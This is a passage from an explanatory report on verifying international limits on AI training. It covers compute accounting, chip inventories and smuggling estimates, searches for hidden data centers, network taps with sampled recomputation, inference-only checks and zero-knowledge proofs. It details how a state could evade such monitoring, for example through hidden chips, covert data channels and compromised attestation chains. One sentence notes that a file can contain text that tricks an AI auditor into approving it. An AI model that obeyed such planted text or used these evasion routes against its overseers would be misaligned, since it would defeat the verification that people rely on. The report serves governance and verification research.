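The design also does not yet cover traffic inside a machine, training across several data centers, or sparse models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only a fraction of their weights on each token.

Taps on the declared cluster also provide no information about A's other 160,000 chips, which could perform 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 43 days. Shavit's inspectors would sample the logs of those chips as well. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes that A verify every job in its data centers and show that the jobs together account for the full capacity.

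B could instead rule out large-scale training on those chips without learning what they are running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing the chips into small groups and keeping the connections between groups too slow for them to train one model together. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, looks for a property that inference naturally has and large-scale training cannot have, so that A could prove that no such training is happening while it continues to serve its models.

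### What the limit should count

Governments already use training compute as a threshold. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order used 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. Both relied on developers' own reports. A treaty that used such a number would raise the same question of what to count.

Reinforcement learning makes this hard. A model attempts tasks such as math problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose A has its finished model write 20 trillion tokens of attempts, then trains it on the best 10 trillion. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the attempts take 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and training on the selected half takes another 3 × 10²⁵. A's total is 9 × 10²⁵ if only training counts, which complies with the agreement, but counting the attempts raises it to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which breaks the agreement.

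The treaty would also have to specify whether operations count twice when chips repeat them to save memory, and whether further training of an old model counts as part of the old run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to reach advanced capabilities while staying below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model after training. A developer can also use more computation for inference, for example by having the model reason for longer or try each problem many times. In the paper's example, this might reduce the training needed for a capability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. None of the existing thresholds the paper surveys places any obligation on inference.

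Reinforcement learning is harder to check as well as to define. The model produces the data as it trains, so A cannot commit to it beforehand or put it in a random order, and a rerun has to reproduce the model's attempts. Shavit acknowledged this problem in 2023. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that A commit to the random numbers used in each attempt, so that the same model would produce the same text again. They would start with math and coding tasks, where a simple program can grade the answers.

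Baker and colleagues' broader reply to these objections is that verifying any rule mostly means establishing which model, data and code a developer used. Once B has that evidence, it can replace the final multiplication with another test. The trusted cluster could measure whether the model helps people build weapons, or search the training data for forbidden biological sequences. In the zero-knowledge design, A could commit to using no reinforcement learning, or to keeping the share of text flagged by a public classifier below a set level.

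The reply is persuasive for rules that only a large violation can break. A second trillion-token dataset is easy to detect, but almost any sample would miss a few forbidden documents among 20 trillion tokens. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect checks on data and procedure to need something closer to their denser program, which uses 500 to 1,000 full-step challenges and costs $7 million to $14 million.

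Inference remains a problem even with perfect evidence about training, because a model's abilities depend partly on how much computation its user gives it for each question. B would have to test the model with as much computation per question as A might use, and would need records of A's inference to know how much that is.

B cannot enforce a limit on training operations by testing only the finished model, since two models can reach the same score after very different amounts of training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, using an amount of computation that does not grow with the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops a proof of this kind for large language models. Such a proof could support a cap on capability, but A might submit an early checkpoint and withhold the stronger final model.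 To rule that out, B would still need the chip logs and the training record.

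## Counting AI chips and searching for hidden ones

Suppose State A keeps 20,000 chips in a building that State B does not know about. At the speed assumed earlier, these chips would finish a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months. B could monitor all 200,000 of A's declared chips perfectly and still find nothing wrong. B therefore also has to know how many chips A has and where they are.

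If states agreed to pause training today, counting chips would matter even more. David (in Somerville) expects that they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Checking that a known data center has shut down is fairly easy, so most of the remaining risk would come from unknown ones.

### The balance of chips

A starts by declaring its data centers and the chips in them, preferably with each chip's model, serial number and place in the rack. States may be more willing to hand over this list than an account of what the chips do, because the list contains no weights or code. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk.

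B compares the declaration with production and shipping records from the few companies that make advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest following a random sample of chips from the factory to their eventual destruction, and perhaps exempting users who own only a few. After a year, inspectors count the chips again and draw up a balance like the IAEA's for nuclear material:

| Item | Chips |
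|---|---|
| Opening stock | 180,000 |
| Delivered by the makers | + 40,000 |
| Sold abroad | − 6,000 |
| Failed and scrapped, with remains shown to inspectors | − 8,800 |
| Expected stock | 205,200 |
| Closing count | 200,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 5,200 |

The inspectors now investigate the difference. Suppose the manufacturer's repair records list the serial numbers of 2,600 missing chips, and inspectors find another 1,300 in crates at a customs warehouse. A says the remaining 1,300 burned out and a recycler shredded them. This may be true, since thousands of chips in such a large stock could fail in a year, but A would say the same if the chips were running in a hidden room. The agreement should therefore count a chip as scrapped only after inspectors have matched its remains to its serial number.

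A forbidden run would take about six years on 1,300 chips. If A failed to account for that many every year for ten years, the missing chips would total 13,000, enough to complete the run in about seven months. B should therefore keep a running total of unexplained chips instead of starting afresh from each new count. It should also track each type of chip separately, because newer ones are faster. Analysts often convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity.

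A state with its own chip factory controls some of the production records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early catalogue of ten methods, lists local manufacture as a way to evade customs checks and includes factory inspections among the methods. Inspectors would also have to check the rejected chips, because a factory could report working chips as defective. If a factory processes 10,000 silicon wafers with room for 60 chips on each, and reports that 60% of the chips work when the true share is 65%, it can leave 30,000 working chips out of its records.

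### Inside a declared data center

Suppose one of A's sites has 40,000 chips, eight to a server. Before the inspectors arrive, A sends B a commitment to a list of all 5,000 servers and their positions. The inspectors count every server, then choose at random which ones to open. As with forged training segments, a sample of 44 would almost certainly expose A if a tenth of the servers were empty cases. If only one in a hundred were empty, the inspectors would need to open about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one.

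In each chosen server, inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with A's list and the maker's records. Since A could print a genuine number on a dummy chip, they also need to see each chip work or obtain a signed report from it.

Inspectors then follow a random sample of cables from end to end. A cable that disappears into a wall may lead to an undeclared room. A fast link between two groups of chips may break a rule that keeps the groups apart. They can also compare the building's outside dimensions with the floor plan, and its cooling capacity with the heat that the declared chips produce. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of visiting sites during construction to look for hidden rooms.

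Before leaving, the inspectors seal the cabinets they have counted, and at the next visit they examine a random sample of the seals. Without seals, A could truck 5,000 chips to another site overnight and have the inspectors count them twice. Counting every site on the same day would also prevent this, but would take many more inspectors.

Both sides want to control who enters. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times, and A would want the same protection against someone planting a device or copying data. B needs to know who enters between visits, because A's technicians must open cabinets to replace failed chips. With cameras at the doors and a log of broken seals, B can match each opening to a repair and each removed chip to an entry in the books.

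### Chips made or smuggled before the agreement

If A leaves 20,000 chips off its opening declaration, its chip accounts will still balance every year afterward. To discover the omission, B has to reconstruct A's past purchases. This is especially difficult for smuggled chips, because the makers' records may list them in another country.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world total, which Epoch AI puts at around 20 million H100-equivalents.

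Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first scaled up known cases of diverted chips to allow for undiscovered ones and gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and gave about 700,000. The range is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch's central assumption is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

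A gap in the count can be hard to interpret. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some or all of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but under Epoch's model it is also possible that none did.

Investigators can look for missing chips in other records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. US authorities also reportedly hid location trackers in some server shipments (Crouse, 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*). A broader check compares the supply of chips with demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*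 tries to count every chip that China has obtained, and a companion article estimates how many China would need to train and run its models. This comparison would not reveal chips that a state uses only for secret models.

According to Epoch, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. If the Chinese government wanted to comply, it could probably find and declare many of these chips, especially if the agreement included an amnesty for past smuggling. But it might hide them if it wanted to cheat, knowing that the chipmakers' records listed them as being elsewhere.

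Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. A count by country would include the rented chips but would not show who was using them, so the host countries would also need to take part in verification.

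### Searching for hidden data centers

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, A's 20,000 hidden chips would draw 28 megawatts. Almost all of that becomes heat. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and deliveries, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared especially promising, but A could build underground or pump the heat into a lake.

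Power-grid data, obtained by agreement or espionage, might also reveal the site to B. A could avoid this by building the data center inside a power plant, so that its electricity never enters the grid, or by putting the chips beside an aluminum smelter that uses twenty times as much power.

Smaller sites are harder to find. If A split its chips among 40 buildings, each would draw only 0.7 megawatts, about as much as a large office building. Training one model across many sites is more difficult, but Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at it.

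Data centers need specialized equipment besides chips, so suppliers' records may reveal a customer with no declared site. Banks can flag unusual payments, although shell companies make them harder to trace. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, supplier records and financial audits as supplements to the main layers, because a determined state can get around them. But evading them may expose the state in other ways. For example, an underwater data center would be hard to see from space, but few companies have experience building one, and any of their employees might reveal the project.

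### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Baker and colleagues' three personnel-based layers are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They require little new technology and can reveal hidden sites as well as false reports from known ones. Large AI projects involve many potential informants. Meta credited 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers.

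A whistleblower program makes it easier and more rewarding for employees to report violations. B could show employees parts of their employer's declaration, so that a technician who works among 600 cabinets can object if it lists only 500. Because A might block phone calls and messages, Baker and colleagues and Wasil and colleagues both suggest regular in-person meetings. Payments can also encourage reports. A US program for reporting securities fraud pays informants 10–30% of the penalties, and it paid three people $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds.

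An engineer on a secret state project takes a much greater risk, perhaps a charge of treason, and may be unable to leave the country to enjoy a reward. The number of people who know also matters. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, B would have a 95% chance of hearing about it. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%. These figures are probably too high, because A would choose loyal people and watch them all.

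Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody wants to report it. Inspectors might ask ten maintenance workers separately how many halls they service and look for contradictions. But A can coach its staff, and inspectors may not know the names of anyone who works at a hidden site. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because they could be abused.

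Intelligence agencies can recruit agents, intercept messages and break into computers without A's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. But B may be unwilling to reveal how it obtained the evidence, and other states may distrust an accusation from A's rival. The evidence would be more useful if the agreement let B request an inspection of the suspected site without first proving a violation.

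Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three layers would be. A small, loyal and closely watched team would weaken all three, so the layers are also less independent than they may appear. AI could shrink such teams further, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring automated engineers to report violations. A country breaking the agreement would then need someone to remove or omit that behavior, and that person could become an informant.

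### How much could stay hidden

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026, imagines the United States and China agreeing in 2029 to develop AI slowly under mutual inspection. The scenario's creators estimate that the two countries could track down all but 1.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text.

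One scenario for an agreement between two states assumes that most AI chips are in data centers the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and that manufacturers' customer records would lead to the rest. The states would then move the chips to licensed sites that both could inspect. By the scenario's calculations, a secret project using the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement is meant to achieve its aims before then.

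Epoch's estimate suggests that 98.5% would be difficult to reach in China. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's total at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million, and inspectors could have missed only 1.5% of that, or 30,000. They would have had to find more than 95% of the smuggled chips, even if they had located every other chip. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also describes large-scale evasion, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China.

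But these figures measure smuggling, and a search with China's cooperation might find most of the smuggled chips. By 2029, those chips may also be a small part of a much larger stock.

Whether 1.5% is an acceptable gap depends on the agreement. *Plan A* relies on a secret project falling far behind because it has so little compute. That argument does not work for a fixed limit on training, because a state with 30,000 H100-equivalents could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months.

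## Recording data center traffic and recomputing samples

Once State B knows where A's chips are, it has to find out what they are computing. In an approach that became prominent in 2026, B installs its own equipment on the cables that carry questions to the chips and answers from them. A chip running a language model is of no use without this traffic. B could instead use reports from the chips, but it would then depend on hardware that A has held for years.

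*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes such a system from end to end. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the draft partly to invite corrections. The aim is a system that two hostile states could add to existing data centers within weeks or months, mostly with off-the-shelf parts. It should cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the whole system yet.

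The design is meant to verify rules about how models are used, as well as limits on training. A and B might also agree to run only models from an approved list, and never to use them for fraud or weapons development. The hardest violation to detect would then be an approved model doing forbidden work, because only the text would reveal it. B therefore needs evidence about each job, not just monthly totals.

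### One request, from question to verdict

An AI data center has a very fast backend network, which carries numbers between chips working on the same model, and a slower frontend network, which carries questions, answers and files in and out. Cankaya puts the taps on the frontend, where there is less traffic and more of it is readable text. Each tap covers a self-contained group of perhaps a few hundred chips. Guards, sensors and inspectors have to make sure the group has no other connection to the outside.

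Suppose someone in A asks a chatbot to summarize a lease. The request reaches the group of chips through a cable, and the summary returns along the same cable. A splitter made of fused glass fibers sends a copy of the light in the cable to B's tap, a simple circuit that runs no software and cannot distinguish one kind of data from another. The tap divides the data into blocks and computes a hash of each. The blocks don't follow message boundaries, so one hash may cover the end of the lease and the start of another user's question.

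The hashes leave the building on a fiber that also splits, so A and B each receive and store the same hashes. Each side records the arrival times itself, because a tap that supplied the timestamps could hide stolen data in their last digits. A also keeps its own copy of the traffic and recomputes the hashes. If they match, A knows that B's tap has sent out nothing else.

A then stores the traffic, or whatever A needs to regenerate it. If a rack passes 5 megabytes a second, a month's traffic comes to about 13 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A also writes a manifest listing which hashes cover which job, so that B can choose what kind of job to ask about. B does not have to trust the manifest, and will discover a false entry if it picks that entry to check.

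Three weeks later, B chooses some hashes at random, and they include the ones for the lease. B sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed environment, a few racks of computers inside A's data center with no ordinary network connection. A has to supply the manifest entry, the original job's technical settings and the traffic behind the chosen hashes. The computers hash the traffic again and compare the result with Tuesday's hashes. If the hashes match, the computers reassemble the question and answer from the blocks.

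Next they run the model on the lease again to see whether it writes the same summary. This takes a fast machine, and fast machines are too complex for anyone to be sure they haven't been compromised. A small, simple computer therefore sends the fast machine the prompt but not the recorded summary, so a compromised machine cannot pass by copying it. Other software then checks whether the job was inference, whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was permitted.

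Each side checks the results on computers it trusts, which lets rivals cross-check each other's devices. A verdict leaves the environment only if the computers agree, and both sides see it. For an innocent lease, the verdict could contain only the hashes that B had asked about.

B can repeat the judgment later with better software. If A disguised a forbidden job well enough to pass in March, a new program might recognize it in September, as long as A still has to keep the records. To cheat, A would have to guess what future software can detect.

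### When a check fails

A fails the check outright if it cannot produce the data behind a hash, or if the data do not match the hash, because A agreed to keep those records and the tap had already fixed what they must contain.

A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret. A may have run another job or reported false settings, or there may have been a technical fault. Faulty chips are a less likely cause for inference than for training, because each request uses much less chip time. A request that occupies 72 chips for ten seconds takes 0.2 chip-hours, so at the error rate reported earlier, a silent fault would affect about one request in 50,000 to 500,000. A single step of A's training run takes about 42 chip-hours, roughly 200 times as much. For inference, software bugs and incomplete records may well cause more mismatches than faulty chips do.

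If the computers in the sealed environment disagree with each other, no verdict leaves and an investigation starts. Withholding the verdict protects A from a computer that could be used to smuggle data out in it. But a deliberate failure still leaks one bit of information to B, and a long series of failures could encode a message. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate.

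Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve, since this is partly a political question. False alarms will soon destroy the agreement if B treats every mismatch as cheating, but the checks won't deter cheating if A can blame every mismatch on a bug. Cankaya proposes extensive testing beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like, and then an agreed procedure in which A discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear. This procedure may be harder to design than the taps, because the most ambiguous cases would require the most disclosure.

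### Getting the same answer twice

The same model can give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this happens even when the operator turns off all deliberate randomness and the model always picks the most likely next token. One reason is that servers process many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

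This would let A hide information from B in the variation, by choosing among several answers that would all look plausible on a rerun. Two untampered computers in the sealed environment might also produce different outputs and set off a false alarm.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also by Cankaya, describes a way around this in which A records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and the size of each batch. Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With these records, a computer can imitate the original chip's rounding, even on a different kind of chip. The demonstration used Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The imitation is still slow, but this matters less for a small random sample than it would for all of A's traffic.

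A could also make its chips add numbers in a fixed order. DeepSeek describes the resulting slowdown in its training runs as minimal, and Thinking Machines estimates it at about 5%, within the range that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured. These figures are all for training, though. The slowdown might be larger when serving users, because the large companies have finely tuned their systems for that work.

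### What the sealed environment could leak

A will worry most about the sealed environment, because computers that B controls handle A's weights and its users' messages there. Even without a cable, a computer can leak a little information, for example through radio signals or fluctuations in the power supply. Cankaya thinks filters, enclosures and jamming can realistically keep such leaks below kilobits per second, but that eliminating them is much harder.

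At one kilobit a second, A's 500-billion-weight model would take about 127 years to leak, assuming one byte per weight, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. The defense could therefore protect the weights almost perfectly while doing little for a user's private letter or A's algorithmic secrets. Many of the ideas that make one company's training better than another's would fit on a page or two.

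Cankaya accepts that even a leak of a few bits could matter here. The remedy is to keep the environment small, perhaps three racks, and guard it far more strictly than anyone could guard a whole data center. If every data center has its own environment, A's data never leave the building, but each environment is one more place where data could leak. A few shared environments would be easier to guard, but A would have to send encrypted secrets to them.

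Part of the system also has to read what users wrote to recognize forbidden uses. With millions of requests, the reader would be a program, probably a language model. Cankaya points to *Agentic Witnessing*, a design in which an AI auditor reads private files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This limits what the auditor can reveal, but does not make its judgments reliable. For example, a file may contain text that tricks the auditor into approving it. Even a small rate of false accusations would also add up to many across a large sample.

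Users in A would thus be promised that no person in B sees their messages, though software could still read them. A government that already allows companies to scan messages for abuse might accept this. It might still refuse it for hospitals, law firms or its own army, and each exemption would give A a place to hide other work.

### Traffic that nobody can explain

Besides questions and answers, the cable carries engineers' logins, files that servers load, and messages that programs exchange to assign work to machines. Ideally, the sealed environment could reproduce every outgoing byte from earlier incoming traffic, because anything it cannot reproduce might contain the results of undeclared work.

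If a rack sends 5 megabytes a second and 2% of that traffic is unexplained, the gap is 8.6 gigabytes a day, enough for about two billion tokens of undeclared output. Cankaya treats how much of the traffic can be explained as an open question and asks engineers which compromises they would have to make. Nobody has published a good breakdown of the traffic that enters and leaves an AI data center, so it is hard to estimate how large the gap would be.

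Operating systems cut data into packets differently from run to run, which causes part of the variation. Special networking software can make this repeatable. A sender could also hide a message in the packets' header fields or timing. A device called an active warden removes such messages by rewriting the headers and evening out the timing. Researchers at Rice University built a fast one from a programmable network switch, but an agreement between rivals would probably need a version with its rules fixed in the circuit, which nobody has made.

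A tap also records nothing about work that stays inside the group of chips. A could let the chips compute for a week and then try to get the result out by another route. Cankaya proposes a further check that compares the chips' memory and computing capacity with the declared work, but this part of the design is unfinished.

### Telling inference from training

Many researchers now hope to start by verifying that monitored chips run only inference, which would support a pause on large training runs. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the field's effort into this approach. The approach requires a way to tell inference from training that A cannot easily get around.

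One method is for A and B to agree on a list of hashes for approved models and the programs that run them. A sampled job passes only if a listed program and a listed model produce the recorded output, and the list excludes programs that adjust weights. Someone has to read each program before it is listed, but a skilled programmer can disguise what a program does, and no general test can sort all possible programs correctly. The states could avoid this problem by allowing only programs with a simple, fixed structure, although this would also exclude some harmless ones.

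Sampling will still miss small amounts of other work, so further limits should keep that work from adding up to a large training run.

**Bandwidth limits.** Chips that train a model together must exchange updates to the weights, which takes far more data than sending text. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would physically remove the backend network between racks. That step alone might not slow training much, because by one rough estimate the frontend network can carry about 1 terabyte a second per rack, a quarter of what the backend can. Inference on text needs only a few megabytes a second, so the states could also limit each rack's frontend connection to, say, 10 megabytes a second.

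At that speed, one full set of adjustments to A's 500-billion-weight model would take 14 hours to send, while a whole step in the training run described earlier took 3.75 seconds.

A could instead use a training method that needs less communication, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally sends the others a compressed summary of what has changed. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained this way, with summaries exchanged every 30 steps and compressed 146-fold. For A's model, such a summary would be about 14 gigabytes and take 23 minutes to send. If 30 steps take five minutes, training would be between five and six times slower. A could still complete the run, but it would take about eight months instead of 43 days, which is a serious delay.

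The real slowdown could be much greater. Covenant-72B used only 20 copies, and a large data center with one copy per rack would need thousands. There is little public research on how well training works with so many copies and so little communication. But these training methods are improving, so a limit that works today might have to be lowered later. A limit set for text would also rule out services that generate video or let a model watch a computer screen, which need much more data.

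**Memory wipes.** Even a slow connection is enough if a rack can save up its progress for weeks, so B could require A to clear each rack's memory regularly and reload it only with approved weights. To prove that the memory is clear, A fills all of it with random data from B, and B asks A to return randomly chosen pieces. If A had kept something else in the memory, some of the random data would be missing. B also has to time the replies or cut the rack off from other machines, since A could otherwise fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing alone can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's.

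In Amodo's first test, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. A rack on that schedule would do hardly any other work. The storage drives are the slow part, because a chip's working memory is much faster to fill. If A moved the drives out of the racks, a wipe might take about 43 minutes by Amodo's figures. Wiping every 12 hours would then take up 6% of the rack's time, and the interval would be shorter than the 14 hours that a full set of adjustments needs to leave. The combination looks promising in theory, but Amodo's test was only a first attempt, and nobody has shown that a drive-free rack can serve a large model efficiently.

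**Compartmentalized workloads.** B could also set limits on each job without knowing what program A runs. In their 2026 paper on proofs of compartmentalization, Reuter and colleagues require that all of a cluster's traffic divide into pairs of one input and one output, each with a maximum size. Each output must be computable from its input, plus weights and code that A has frozen in advance, using no more than a set amount of computation.

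Ordinary inference fits within such limits. A request with a million tokens of text is about 2 megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, would need about a million times as much input and computation to produce its one output, the trained model.

A might try to disguise training by dividing it into steps, each with no more text than an ordinary request. But every step starts from the previous step's weights and other running values that the training program keeps. These change constantly, so they are not part of what A froze, and A would have to count them as input. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, they take up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, or five to ten million times the size of the million-token request. A could use various tricks to shrink them, but would have to shrink them enormously to disguise the training.

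The main advantage for A is secrecy. The rerun can take place on a machine that A trusts, because B only has to check the machine's limits from outside and compare hashes. A's code and its users' messages never enter a computer that B controls. But B learns nothing about what the model was used for, so the method suits a ban on training rather than a ban on particular uses. The paper is new, and other researchers have yet to establish whether these limits hold against a determined cheater.

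All of these methods can miss reinforcement learning, in which most of the computation goes into having the model attempt tasks. Monitored chips could produce those attempts as ordinary inference with an approved model, while a much smaller hidden cluster used them for training. B's search for hidden chips therefore matters even if every declared chip runs only inference.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

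With a zero-knowledge proof, B could check an answer without its machines reading A's data. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a "plan B" until they require little enough computation. They have improved quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that they were long many orders of magnitude slower than inference, but that the gap has been closing over the past two years.

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the prototype's intended uses include checking that a service has not secretly substituted a cheaper model and verifying compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

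*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports measurements from tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token.

| Measurement | FlashProve on one H100 chip |
|---|---|
| One-time commitment to the weights | About 39 minutes, good for some 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with ordinary inference | 70 to 95 times the chip time |
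| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds, on an ordinary processor |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |

The cost is far below Baker and colleagues' estimate for early 2025, which used a different model and method. FlashProve is faster partly because its work depends on the 17 billion weights in use, not all 400 billion. It also proves finished answers in batches, which is more efficient than proving each token as the model generates it. Unlike *Sable*, it keeps the weights secret.

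If A had to prove every answer, it would need 70 more chips for each one serving users, which would be ruinously expensive. But the tap has already recorded what A's chips sent, and A can't change that record, so B can wait and ask for proofs of a few random answers. If B asks for proofs of one answer in a million, they add less than 0.01% to A's computing.

Cankaya works through an example with 200,000 chips, the same number as A has, answering 17 billion requests a day. Even with an older system that takes 803 seconds per proof, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 answers daily. At FlashProve's reported speed, one chip could produce over 9,000 proofs a day for short requests. If 11,000 proofs all succeeded, B could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the day's requests, or almost five million, broke the rule. A sample of this size could establish that A is not running another model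 on a large scale, but could easily miss a few thousand forbidden answers.

The limit of 1,024 tokens is a more serious obstacle. That is about 750 words for the question and answer together, so the lease would not fit. Proofs of long requests take a lot of computation because they have to cover the model's work on all the earlier text, even if B cares only about the last sentence. Many current AI agents work with hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. Anchuri and colleagues' spot checks need much less computation but give weaker assurance.

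B would still need the taps to know that A has not left out other answers. If the agreement forbids certain uses, B would also need some way to judge the text. The proof system can also have bugs. Programming errors in earlier systems allowed people to prove false statements without anyone noticing.

Finally, the proof has to cover the exact answer that the tap recorded, because one different token would change the hash. The conversion to exact arithmetic barely affects a model's quality, but it can change an occasional word. Cankaya considers reproducing a chip's rounding inside a proof to be an open problem. Until someone solves it, A would have to serve users a version of the model that the proof system can match token for token, or B would have to accept small discrepancies that a cheater could exploit.

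## Deciding whose chips and keys to trust

Taps, recomputation and cryptographic proofs all rely on electronics, so State B has to decide whose designs and manufacturing to trust. This problem is most serious for attestation, in which A's own AI chips sign reports about the software they run. B would need little extra equipment, because current data center GPUs can already produce such reports. But B would first have to accept a *root of trust*, which is a key, circuit or piece of code that must be uncompromised for any later check to be reliable.

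### From a GPU's report back to its maker

Suppose B wants to know whether one of A's Nvidia H100s runs approved firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these chips, describes how the evidence leads back to Nvidia:

1. Nvidia gives each GPU a secret key, fixed permanently in the hardware, and a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the power comes on, the GPU runs boot code that nobody can change after manufacture. Each stage of firmware starts only after an earlier stage has checked its signature. Some boards also have a security chip from another company, Microchip, which checks the first firmware a second time.
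3. The GPU hashes its firmware and mixes the result with its secret to make another key, the attestation key. Different firmware would give a different key.
4. With the attestation key, the GPU signs a report containing 64 records, which hold the hashes of its firmware and settings.
5. Five certificates connect the signature to Nvidia. The GPU's permanent key vouches for the attestation key, and an Nvidia "provisioner" authority vouches for the permanent key. The provisioner's certificate and one for the GPU model lead up to a root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself.
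6. The checking program asks one Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of these certificates, and gets the correct firmware hashes from another. If everything matches, the GPU passes.

The checking program normally runs on the server's main processor, so B needs a report from that chip too. For Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a check that combines Nvidia's report with one from an Intel processor. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) compares Intel's reports with AMD's. Intel's reports depend on a central key and an online service that Intel runs. An AMD processor signs with its own key and needs no online connection, but the certificates for that key still trace back to AMD.

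Every link depends on somebody's honesty:

| Link | Who must be honest | What a dishonest party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and boot code | The designer, and suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks | Build in a hidden function |
| Manufacture | The foundry that prints the chip | Alter the circuits |
| Packaging | The company that mounts the chip in its case | Substitute another chip |
| Permanent key | Whoever installs it | Keep a copy |
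| Certificates | The maker's certificate authority | Certify a key that is not in any chip |
| Firmware | Whoever can sign it | Approve firmware that gives false hashes |
| Revocation list and correct hashes | The maker's online services | Pass a bad chip or fail a good one |
| Main processor's report | Intel or AMD, and their suppliers | Any of the above |

Nvidia fills several of these roles itself, so a government that could compel Nvidia would control most of the chain. If China were checking data centers in the United States, the US government might secretly order Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which are all American companies, to certify false keys. China could therefore trust their signatures little more than the US government's own word. If the United States were checking data centers in China, it might trust Nvidia's signature, but China would have physical control of the chips. China might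 also fear that Nvidia would revoke the certificates of chips that had not been tampered with to make them fail verification.

Neither state could settle these doubts by reading the design, because Nvidia keeps much of it secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tested about four million addresses through which a server can read an H100's control settings. In the protected mode, 1,042 fields still returned values. No public document explains what all of them are for, so an outsider cannot tell whether this is harmless.

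According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the operator of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips also keeps some control, because it still runs the software that manages the switches between the chips. A customer can check each chip's mode and some signs that the switches are working. In an AI agreement, the operator would be A, the party under suspicion.

### When the prover owns the machine

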